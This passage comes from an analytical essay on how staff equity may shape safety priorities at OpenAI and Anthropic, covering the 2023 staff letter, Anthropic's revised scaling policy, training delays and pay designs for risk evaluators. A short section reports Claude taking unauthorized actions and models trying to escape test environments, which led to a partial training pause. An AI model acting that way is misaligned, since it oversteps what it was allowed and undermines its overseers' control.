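| November 22 | 738 of 770 in the final count | Back on track, for up to $1 billion of stock or possibly more |
| February 2024 | | Completed |

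The final count comes from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*. Totals in other accounts range from about 670 to more than 750, partly because people were still signing when the first reports appeared.

### The case that equity drove the letter

The sale depended on Altman's return, which the signatories demanded. Fortune wrote on the Monday that the sale was "as good as dead without Altman", and Thrive was planning on the assumption that he would return. An employee who cared only about money would therefore have signed.

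The planned sale covered only about 4% of the equity value employees could lose. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's share, according to Siegler. The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though early employees probably held much of it. The equity outside the sale depended on OpenAI's survival, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors were considering valuing their own stakes at zero.

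Employees also had power that investors lacked. Investors who had bought units in the spring had no control of the company, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. This protected the board from investors but not from OpenAI's researchers, the "superstakeholders" who could halt the company's work by leaving. Salesforce's chief executive was also trying to recruit them (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*).

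This shows that employees had a strong financial motive and the means to act on it. But the letter would also have appealed to someone who owned no units and wanted to keep working for Altman. Signing required no financial sacrifice, so it is not strong evidence of any particular motive.

### Loyalty and the offer from Microsoft

Some employees acted before anyone had promised them a job. Three senior researchers resigned on Friday, within hours of Brockman's resignation. They risked losing unvested equity, so their resignations are better evidence of loyalty than signing the staff letter on Monday, though they may have expected Altman to start a new company and hire them. GeekWire, which examined court documents, quotes an email from that weekend in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had pledged loyalty to Altman and Brockman and said they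 would quit.

Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee, posted during the crisis about feeling safe speaking openly to the company's leaders and wanting to keep working with them. One reply accused employees of protecting the value of their units. Neither post proves employees' motives, since an employee could both trust Altman and want the sale to go ahead.

Altman would have been at Microsoft too, so loyalty to him does not by itself explain why staff preferred to stay at OpenAI. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider article in which current and former employees said they were reluctant to move to Microsoft, which they thought was slow and bureaucratic, and that they expected to lose money. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but according to Best of AI's summary of the same article, employees doubted it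 would match their equity.

If the threat was largely a bluff, as the article claimed, employees were using Microsoft's offer to get their old company back. That fits the equity explanation, since their units had value only if OpenAI survived, but it also fits a preference for working at OpenAI. The two explanations could be told apart only if the board had guaranteed the share sale without reinstating Altman, which it never offered to do.

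### A board that did not explain itself

Employees had little information to judge the dismissal by. Much more came out through sworn testimony from several people involved, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. A jury ruled in OpenAI's favour in May 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Musk plans to appeal. The verdict does not establish why employees signed the letter.

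Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that his dismissal had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever, also a director, had given examples in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, which he sent by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Employees saw none of this evidence before deciding whether to sign the staff letter.

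Employees did hear from Altman's side. Natasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, concludes that the board failed to persuade executives and staff.

The lack of an explanation could account for much of the anger in the letter, in which the signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". The missing explanation also makes the revolt a poor test of safety priorities. The board asked employees to accept a loss for reasons it would not disclose, rather than in return for a specific reduction in risk, such as delaying a dangerous model.

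### Pressure to sign

Employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Senior executives were at the top of the list, so anyone who refused was publicly disagreeing with their managers and most of their colleagues. As more people signed, signing became less risky and refusing became more noticeable.

Suppose an employee held $5 million in units and expected Altman's absence to halve their value. If one more signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing would be worth $2,500 to that employee. Avoiding trouble with Altman if he returned might easily matter more. Equity could explain why the staff as a whole wanted him back, while social pressure could explain why so few refused to sign.

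Some signatures also did not reflect what the signers thought. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign, although Sutskever testified that she had supplied most or all of the screenshots in his memo. She may have signed because of the crisis that followed the dismissal, rather than because she thought Altman had done nothing wrong.

### Saving the company for the sake of the mission

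Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter too. She told the jury that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. In testimony reproduced by SarkariForms, she said she had understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". If her account is accurate, some employees signed because of their safety priorities.

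Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. He had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter. According to CTech's report of the trial, he testified, ["had I not done this, the company would be destroyed"]. In an earlier deposition, he said he had not been worried about losing his equity.

Sutskever's first decision is more revealing because it went against his financial interest. Lightcap's two figures imply that Sutskever's units were worth about $4 billion, yet he voted to dismiss the person on whom much of the company's value seemed to depend. He may not have understood how much he was risking, however, since he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

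The size of his holding is also uncertain. CTech reports that it was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, which is less than Lightcap's estimate would imply given that OpenAI's valuation had risen almost sixfold in two years. He may have sold some of it, or the estimate may have been too high.

According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the board that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner, a director, replied that it could be consistent. Most employees evidently sided with the executives. Equity may have made that conclusion easier to accept, as Michels's account of party officials would suggest, but Campbell's fear of Microsoft was also a reasonable safety concern.

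Witnesses had reasons to present their motives favourably, and they were recalling events from more than two years earlier. Some still had large financial interests in OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, an employee, confirmed under cross-examination that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). The witnesses' testimony shows that employees had motives other than money, but not how many would have signed the letter if they had owned no equity.

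### Did larger shareholders sign more readily?

Nobody has published a comparison of who signed the staff letter with employees' holdings or length of service, but headcounts allow a rough test for length of service. OpenAI had about 400 employees around the time of the spring sale, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, and about 770 in November, so at least 370 had joined between the sale and November.

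Length of service can have made little difference to who signed the letter, because only 32 people did not sign. If all 32 were recent recruits, about 91% of the recruits would still have signed, and if all 32 had been there since the spring, about 92% of that group would have.

Startup employees usually own none of their equity until they have worked at the company for a year. If OpenAI followed that practice, the recent recruits had no units to sell in the pending sale, yet at least nine in ten signed the letter. They did have unvested equity that OpenAI's collapse would have made worthless, so their signatures are stronger evidence against the sale as a motive than against equity in general.

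Other evidence also suggests that signing differed by role. Gizmodo checked a copy of the letter with 702 names and found that the names of several safety researchers who later resigned were missing, including that of Jan Leike. He and Sutskever led Superalignment, the team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Some of these researchers may have signed later, and absence from the list did not always mean support for the board, since Leike had publicly called for the directors to resign.

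An informal tally compared the same copy with known departures up to September 2024. At least 19 of the 68 employees whose names were missing had left (28%), compared with 37 of the 702 who had signed (5%). The tally is incomplete, and some non-signers may have been away that weekend, but it suggests that non-signers were much more likely to leave, which would have made the remaining workforce more supportive of Altman.

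OpenAI could use its own records to compare the holdings of employees who signed with those of employees in similar jobs who didn't. But only 32 people didn't sign, so OpenAI could detect only a large difference. The order of signatures is also unreliable because the shared document crashed while people were trying to sign.

### Former staff opposed the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace the structure that limited investors' profits. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

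In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's case to consider their objections. One wrote that OpenAI had used its mission as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. Fortune also reported that less than two weeks later, former staff joined the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others in an open letter asking regulators to stop the restructuring.

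OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Microsoft received 27% of the new company and the nonprofit foundation 26%, according to The Next Web, which left 47% for employees and other investors. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement because Microsoft had the right to approve major changes to OpenAI's structure.

Current employees published no letter for or against the restructuring plan comparable to the one in 2023. They had shown that they could reverse a board decision within days, but they did not use that power to defend the nonprofit. This would fit with equity influencing them, since Altman's dismissal had threatened the value of their units, while the restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to raise money. But the restructuring was also slow and technical, and it did not remove a leader they knew. Some employees may also have believed that OpenAI needed the new structure to pay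 for its research.

### Who closed the safety teams?

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Later that year it closed the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell testified that about half left. She saw no role where she could continue the work she cared about.

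In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group formed in 2024 to promote the company's mission, and moved its members to other work. Achiam, the team's leader, became chief futurist. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which technology companies dissolve a team that raises concerns, then make its work everyone's responsibility. Spreading safety work across a company can bring it closer to the products, but it leaves nobody whose main job is to object.

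OpenAI's leaders decided on these closures, so the closures are weak evidence of what most employees would have sacrificed for safety. Those leaders were also under commercial pressure before the $86 billion sale. Murati wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most frequently cited goal was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had described the target as important for securing more investment from Microsoft.

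Microsoft also influenced who would oversee OpenAI after the revolt. Nadella testified that he had objected to two possible directors because of their ties to competitors, and a candidate he suggested later joined the board, according to GeekWire. He said OpenAI could have ignored his advice.

Whatever their reasons for signing the letter, employees probably contributed to these later changes mainly by helping to remove the directors most likely to resist them. The letter restored Altman and forced out three of the four directors who had dismissed him. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

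## What has changed at Anthropic as its value rose?

Anthropic's value rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing in November 2026, and its leaders became less cautious in some ways and more cautious in others. In February 2026 they dropped a pledge to stop training new models under certain conditions. The same month they refused terms the US military wanted, and in November they delayed their next model by at least six weeks. Competition explains much of this at least as well as staff equity does. Anthropic's leaders made these decisions and have not published what employees wanted, so the decisions are weak evidence of the workforce's own safety priorities.

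### Value, headcount and decisions

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* gives a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 and a workforce of 3,000 soon afterwards. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was published in June 2026 and gives a workforce of 2,500, but a version first ran in February, so the number was probably out of date. The table uses the two headcounts as a range. Its February valuation is the $350 billion used for that month's staff share sale plus the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors in the same month. The other valuations and headcounts come from earlier sections.

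| Date | Latest valuation | Employees | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $61.5 billion | More than 800 | Takes a defence contract but rules out two military uses |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 2,500 to 3,000 | Refuses wider military terms and drops the pledge to stop training |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | – | Files confidentially to list, and calls for an option to pause AI development |
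| September 2026 | $965 billion | 5,300 | Has paused some training and moved about 150 engineers to security work |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | More than 5,000 | Delays its next large training run by at least six weeks |

The June call for an option to pause did not require Anthropic to give anything up. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on June 1. Three days later, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and promised to study how a credible pause could work. It did not offer to pause alone. The company had something to lose in the other decisions, so they are better evidence of its priorities.

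### From a few safety researchers to 5,300 people

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly over safety and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Dario and Daniela Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, whose philanthropy promoted the movement, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

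In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls being recruited in late 2022, when his other offer was a short contract with OpenAI's governance team. He decided to join when a cofounder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. A recruiter also asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, which suggests that the recruiter did not expect him to be motivated mainly by money. This is one junior employee's memory of events four years earlier, but it fits Nolan's description of the early staff.

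When Anthropic listed, its median employee had been there for about nine months, according to an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff joined after mid-February 2026, around the time the company dropped its pledge. People who joined after that decision cannot have caused it, but it may have influenced who applied, just as a line about earnings changed who applied for health work in Uganda.

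Dario Amodei has tried to preserve the culture by spending "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on it. He speaks to the company for an hour every two weeks and answers employees' questions. This is socialisation in Harrison and Carroll's sense. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him saying in February that everyone at Anthropic trusted their colleagues were "working for the right reason". By August, according to the second-hand account mentioned earlier, he was questioning newer employees' reasons for joining.

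Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center".

Five people are too few to represent 5,300, and three of the five had left, which makes them more likely than average to be dissatisfied. Rapid growth alone could also explain their account, since less committed recruits can dilute a culture however the company pays them. The headline of Nolan's article mentions "IPO hopefuls", people drawn by the prospect of a listing. If many recruits joined for that reason, equity would be affecting who joins the company, but nobody has published an estimate of how many did.

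### The pledge to stop training

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules about which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to stop training once a model reached a certain level of capability, unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge.

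According to a summary on the site Mentat, Anthropic now promises to pause only if it judges it is leading the race and the risk is "material". It kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, its safety officer and board oversight. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* adds that the company will publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grade its own progress.

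If tests suggested that a new model could escape human control while a competitor was two months ahead, Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop training until its safeguards were adequate. The new rule would let the company continue because it was not in the lead.

Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the new policy was a renewed commitment to safety, because the world would be no safer if one lab stopped while the others continued.

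Someone with no shares could accept that argument, but Kaplan had a strong financial reason to find it convincing. He is one of the seven cofounders, who each held around $20 billion in shares by the listing. If equity influenced this decision, it may have done so through a few founders rather than thousands of employees.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the company's explanation. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and so created the race they now used as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. This criticism applies more to the industry than to Anthropic, if Amodei is right that his company has long supported mandatory risk assessments. Either way, competition would have been a real pressure by 2026.

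The new wording also leaves more room for self-serving bias, because people who own shares must judge whether a lab is ahead and whether a risk is material. In the auditing experiments described earlier, people in a similar position sincerely favoured the side they were linked to. An automatic rule would have limited this bias, although someone would still have had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

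### Refusing the military in the same month

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense. According to Fudan University, Anthropic ruled out using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government later wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

In response, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

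The refusal risked a lot of money, which makes it some of the best evidence against drift. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases. But its Claude app became more popular afterwards, and its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, based on figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, so the net cost is unknown.

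Anthropic refused two military uses in the same month, and at the same valuation, as it dropped its pledge to stop training. The value of employees' equity alone therefore cannot explain why one decision was cautious and the other was not. Competition explains the difference somewhat better. Stopping training would have let other labs overtake Anthropic, while refusing the military uses lost it one customer, though a very large one.

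### Limits on Mythos and a partial pause in training

Anthropic also limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. Limiting access reduces the chance of misuse and gives up potential sales, but a company might do it partly for commercial reasons, such as lacking the computing power to serve everyone. Computing power was scarce enough that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term supplies in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than it paid under long contracts.

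The company made a more visible sacrifice that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that the transfers had begun in April and that Anthropic built a system to block models that try to escape their test environments.

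The engineers who moved made up about 3% of the workforce, but pausing new features affected more people and had a direct commercial cost. Even an owner who cared only about profit might have accepted the pause, because a lab whose models break into other companies' systems could lose customers and face lawsuits.

OpenAI took similar steps. This is consistent with competition as the explanation, since each lab could slow down with less fear that the other would take advantage. Equity could also be an explanation, because OpenAI's staff hold large amounts of it too.

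### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement, in which he says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

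Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up about half of it.

The effect on AI risk looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from another measure Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. He estimates that this wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it as AI progress accelerated.

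How highly the company prioritized safety depends on how much it was willing to lose, so a small benefit does not prove that the priority was low. A rough calculation suggests that the financial cost was also modest. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth, a six-week delay would have cost about $1.6 billion in sales, or 0.1% of the company's value at the offer price. An employee with the average holding of $44 million would have lost about $46,000 if the shares had fallen by the same proportion.

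The loss would be much larger if a competitor took the lead permanently, but it would have to reach $150 billion to match the 10% fall in the share price in the earlier definition of a safety-first employee. Supporting this delay is therefore an easier test than the earlier one, especially as most employees cannot sell their remaining shares until after the delay is due to end.

The delay still doesn't fit well with a simple theory that a lab becomes steadily less cautious as its wealth grows. Anthropic was worth almost four times as much in November as when it dropped its pledge in February, yet it accepted a real delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's listing documents that it would not slow down on its own, but within five weeks it briefly did.

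Amodei had other reasons to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws to control the pace of AI development and presented Anthropic's own measures as a demonstration. A lab that wants the government to slow its competitors is more persuasive if it has slowed down itself. He also wrote that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other labs copy them when candidates mention them. Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the company's reputation for safety also wins business customers. When caution attracts staff and customers, a cautious decision is weaker evidence of what anyone would sacrifice for safety.

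Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended stop the company once promised.

### Former allies turn against the company

For most of its history, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers outside the company among its closest allies. Some broke with the company in the months before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

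Some outside researchers, who own no Anthropic shares, became more alarmed about AI while the company removed its strongest promise. If new evidence had shown that AI was less dangerous than experts once feared, both the researchers and the company should have become less worried. An honest change of view about the danger therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the February revision, and Anthropic did not offer it as one.

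The split does not show that Anthropic's staff now care less about safety. Critics may have changed more than the company, since AI improved quickly in 2026 and Anthropic moved closer to automating its own research. The critics also have interests of their own. Adler, for example, cofounded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies. Nolan describes only "some prominent figures", so other outside researchers may still support the company.

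### What Anthropic told its investors

Two days before its listing, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It also intends the trustees who choose most of its board to be "financially disinterested", evidently because the founders recognised that owning shares could bias the people who oversee the company. But employees, who carry out the safety tests, have a financial interest in the share price.

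Outside shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to put profit first, because the seven cofounders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The law professor Roberto Tallarita still expects investors to apply pressure if safety decisions lower the share price (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Since investors cannot outvote the founders, a falling share price may influence decisions mainly by reducing the wealth of the founders and staff.

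Like Mowshowitz, Tallarita thinks founders and employees could together overrule the trust, for instance in a dispute over delaying a model. According to NPR, dissolving the trust would take a majority of voting shareholders and the agreement of all seven cofounders, so any one cofounder could prevent it. At the listing ceremony, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", a promise that carries more weight if someone has the power to enforce it.

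Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its first public filing to risks. Nolan reports that it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern existed "within our organization". It also told investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. These warnings are weak evidence of what staff would sacrifice for safety, but they show that Anthropic still describes the danger in public after becoming extremely valuable.

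Mowshowitz points to a conflict between those warnings and the company's business plan, which he reads as a plan to have AI improve itself. He says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed at this. A month later, Amodei wrote that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic stops short of full automation, but its shareholders, including its staff, would profit from getting close to it.

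In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Rijo, reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The weaker policy can therefore still impose duties on Anthropic, even at a commercially sensitive moment.

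### A survey of staff expectations

Anthropic came closest to measuring its employees' views in August 2026, when it asked staff and the American public similar questions about the future of AI. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. Those employees were about a quarter of Anthropic's staff of 5,300 at the end of September. The response rate would be higher than that if Anthropic had invited only some of its staff.

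*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The Korean summary adds that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

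The survey's key findings don't cover how much staff would sacrifice for safety, and they don't separate employees by length of service or equity. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly has more reason to fear it, but also more reason to expect the shares to rise. Oyer and Schaefer's work on stock options suggests that equity tends to attract people who are optimistic about a company's growth, so the staff's high expectations may partly reflect how Anthropic recruits.

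Anthropic could fill this gap by asking employees how large a fall in the share price they would accept in return for a six-month delay. It already surveys its staff, and in 2025 asked 132 engineers how AI was changing their work. If 300 early employees and 300 recent recruits answered, a difference of more than about eight percentage points between the percentages of each group willing to accept a given fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

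## Can pay be designed to protect safety priorities?

A lab can reduce what its employees lose when caution lowers the share price, but every method has a drawback, and nobody has published a test of one inside an AI lab. Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity would weaken the vested-interest effect most directly, but no leading lab has announced that it does this. Anthropic encourages staff to pledge shares to charity, which can give a generous employee even more reason to want the price to rise.

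| Measure | What it could do | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for risk evaluators | Weaken vested interest | Higher salaries | None |
| Donation pledges | Reduce personal gain and attract generous recruits | Matching shares | Anthropic |
| Selling shares | Weaken vested interest | Lost growth, and sometimes lost votes | OpenAI and Anthropic allow sales but have announced no rule requiring them |
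| Safety-linked share awards | Reward caution | Disputes over measurement | None |
| Longer vesting | Expose staff to later harm | Less attractive pay, and objectors find it harder to leave | None |
| Profit caps | Limit vested interest and deter people who mainly want to get rich | Less capital and talent | OpenAI, until 2025 |
| Disclosure and recusal | Limit the damage from a conflict of interest | Less expertise in decisions | Anthropic's trustees and, in part, OpenAI's chair |

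### Cash for the people who judge risk

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposed that labs pay cash to the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. He objected that labs pay nearly all their staff, including these evaluators, partly in shares, so anyone who raises an alarm risks losing a large sum.

Some replies concerned the cost of replacing equity with cash. One commenter estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for 1,000 people would take about $600 million a year. Others answered that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, and that a successful company can sell shares to investors and spend the money on salaries. For 100 evaluators, the cost would be about $60 million a year, roughly Anthropic's revenue every eight hours in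 the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz put the company's funds at $131 billion shortly before it went public.

A lab can match a grant's current value in cash more easily than it can match the value candidates hope their shares will reach. The $1 million grant from March 2025 was worth $24.4 million at the listing. People who expected that growth would have refused $1 million in cash. The evaluators who accepted it would probably have been less optimistic about the company than their colleagues, which may suit a job that involves finding faults.

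If a lab removed the equity without replacing it, an evaluator paid $850,000 would keep about $280,000. Researchers who care about both safety and money might choose product work instead. Those who still took the job would probably be more committed, but the lab would have fewer skilled applicants.

A lab would also have to define who evaluates risk. Safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are clear cases. But executives decide what to do with the results, and they may hold equity too. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of his 2025 pay was stock. One commenter on Scholl's post wanted to remove equity from all technical and policy staff, which would cost far more. A narrower rule would miss an engineer who moved from product work to safety testing and kept shares from the old job.

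Another objection, also raised about Carlsmith's equity, is that colleagues may find a warning more convincing from someone who would lose money by giving it. Suppose a lab tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash flags 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so half of the warnings are correct. An evaluator with a large equity holding flags only 6 dangerous models and 1 safe one. About 86% of these warnings are correct, so colleagues have good reason to believe them, but this evaluator misses 4 dangerous models, while the one paid in cash misses 1.

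Scholl replied that a lab should act on the evidence, preferably under rules set in advance, regardless of how much the person who gave the warning lost by doing so. The commenter who raised the objection agreed but still favoured cash.

With no unvested shares to lose, evaluators paid in cash could also leave more easily, so the lab might lose its objectors sooner.

### Promises to give the money away

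Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledges are not legally binding. The company describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed amounts, dates or recipients (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

For a founder who has pledged 80% of $20 billion in shares to charity, it matters whether the pledge is binding. If the share price fell by 10%, the shares would lose $2 billion in value. Under a binding pledge, the founder would bear $400 million of that loss and charities would bear the rest. Under a revocable pledge, the founder could still reclaim the shares, so the full $2 billion could influence a decision.

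Employees have a separate programme. In 2025 an Anthropic employee said that early staff could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three shares for every one pledged. Later staff could pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part.

A binding pledge to give shares to charity removes the donor's personal gain on those shares, but the donor may still want them to rise for the charity's sake. The table shows what a 10% fall would cost an employee with $40 million in shares.

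| Pledge | Employee's own loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | None |
| Half, with no match | $2 million | $2 million |
| Half, with three shares added for each one | $2 million | $8 million |
| A quarter, with one share added for each one | $3 million | $2 million |

Let w be the value the employee places on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar for themselves. With the larger match, the loss feels like:

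$2 million + (w × $8 million)

With the matched pledge, the loss exceeds the original $4 million if w, the value an employee places on a charity's dollar relative to their own, is above 0.25. An employee who values charity at 50 cents on the dollar would feel the fall in equity value as a $6 million loss, so the pledge would make them less willing to support a delay. Without a match, the pledge would weaken the financial motive to oppose a delay unless they valued a charity's dollar more than their own. Matching therefore strengthens that motive most for the most generous employees, although someone who wanted their donations to reduce AI risk might not accept more risk to fund them.

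Matching donations could help with hiring, because the offer is worth nothing to a candidate who would never donate. If the company adds three dollars to each dollar pledged, someone who values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar they keep (w = 0.5) would value each pledged dollar at $2. The lab can therefore make its pay more valuable to generous candidates without making it more attractive to greedy ones, but candidates who give to charity may not be willing to delay a model.

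The programme also covers only part of the staff's wealth. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. That is less than a tenth of the equity employees held. Other shareholders pay for the matches, a cost Weinberg examines in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Anthropic has given 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50%. If the increases are measured from the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion. Employees who care about the causes the fund supports have a reason to want the share price to reach that level.

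Donors can keep some power over the shares they give away. Many Anthropic employees put pledged shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend which charities receive the money and when. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that a cofounder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities. This could help safety if a founder who cares about it keeps control while giving up most of the personal gain.

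### Selling the shares

An employee who sells their shares no longer gains when the price rises. Selling may not undo a change of belief, since the Israeli investors' views outlasted their holdings. Selling also does little to remove the financial incentive if the employee reinvests the money in other AI companies, or if the lab keeps granting new equity.

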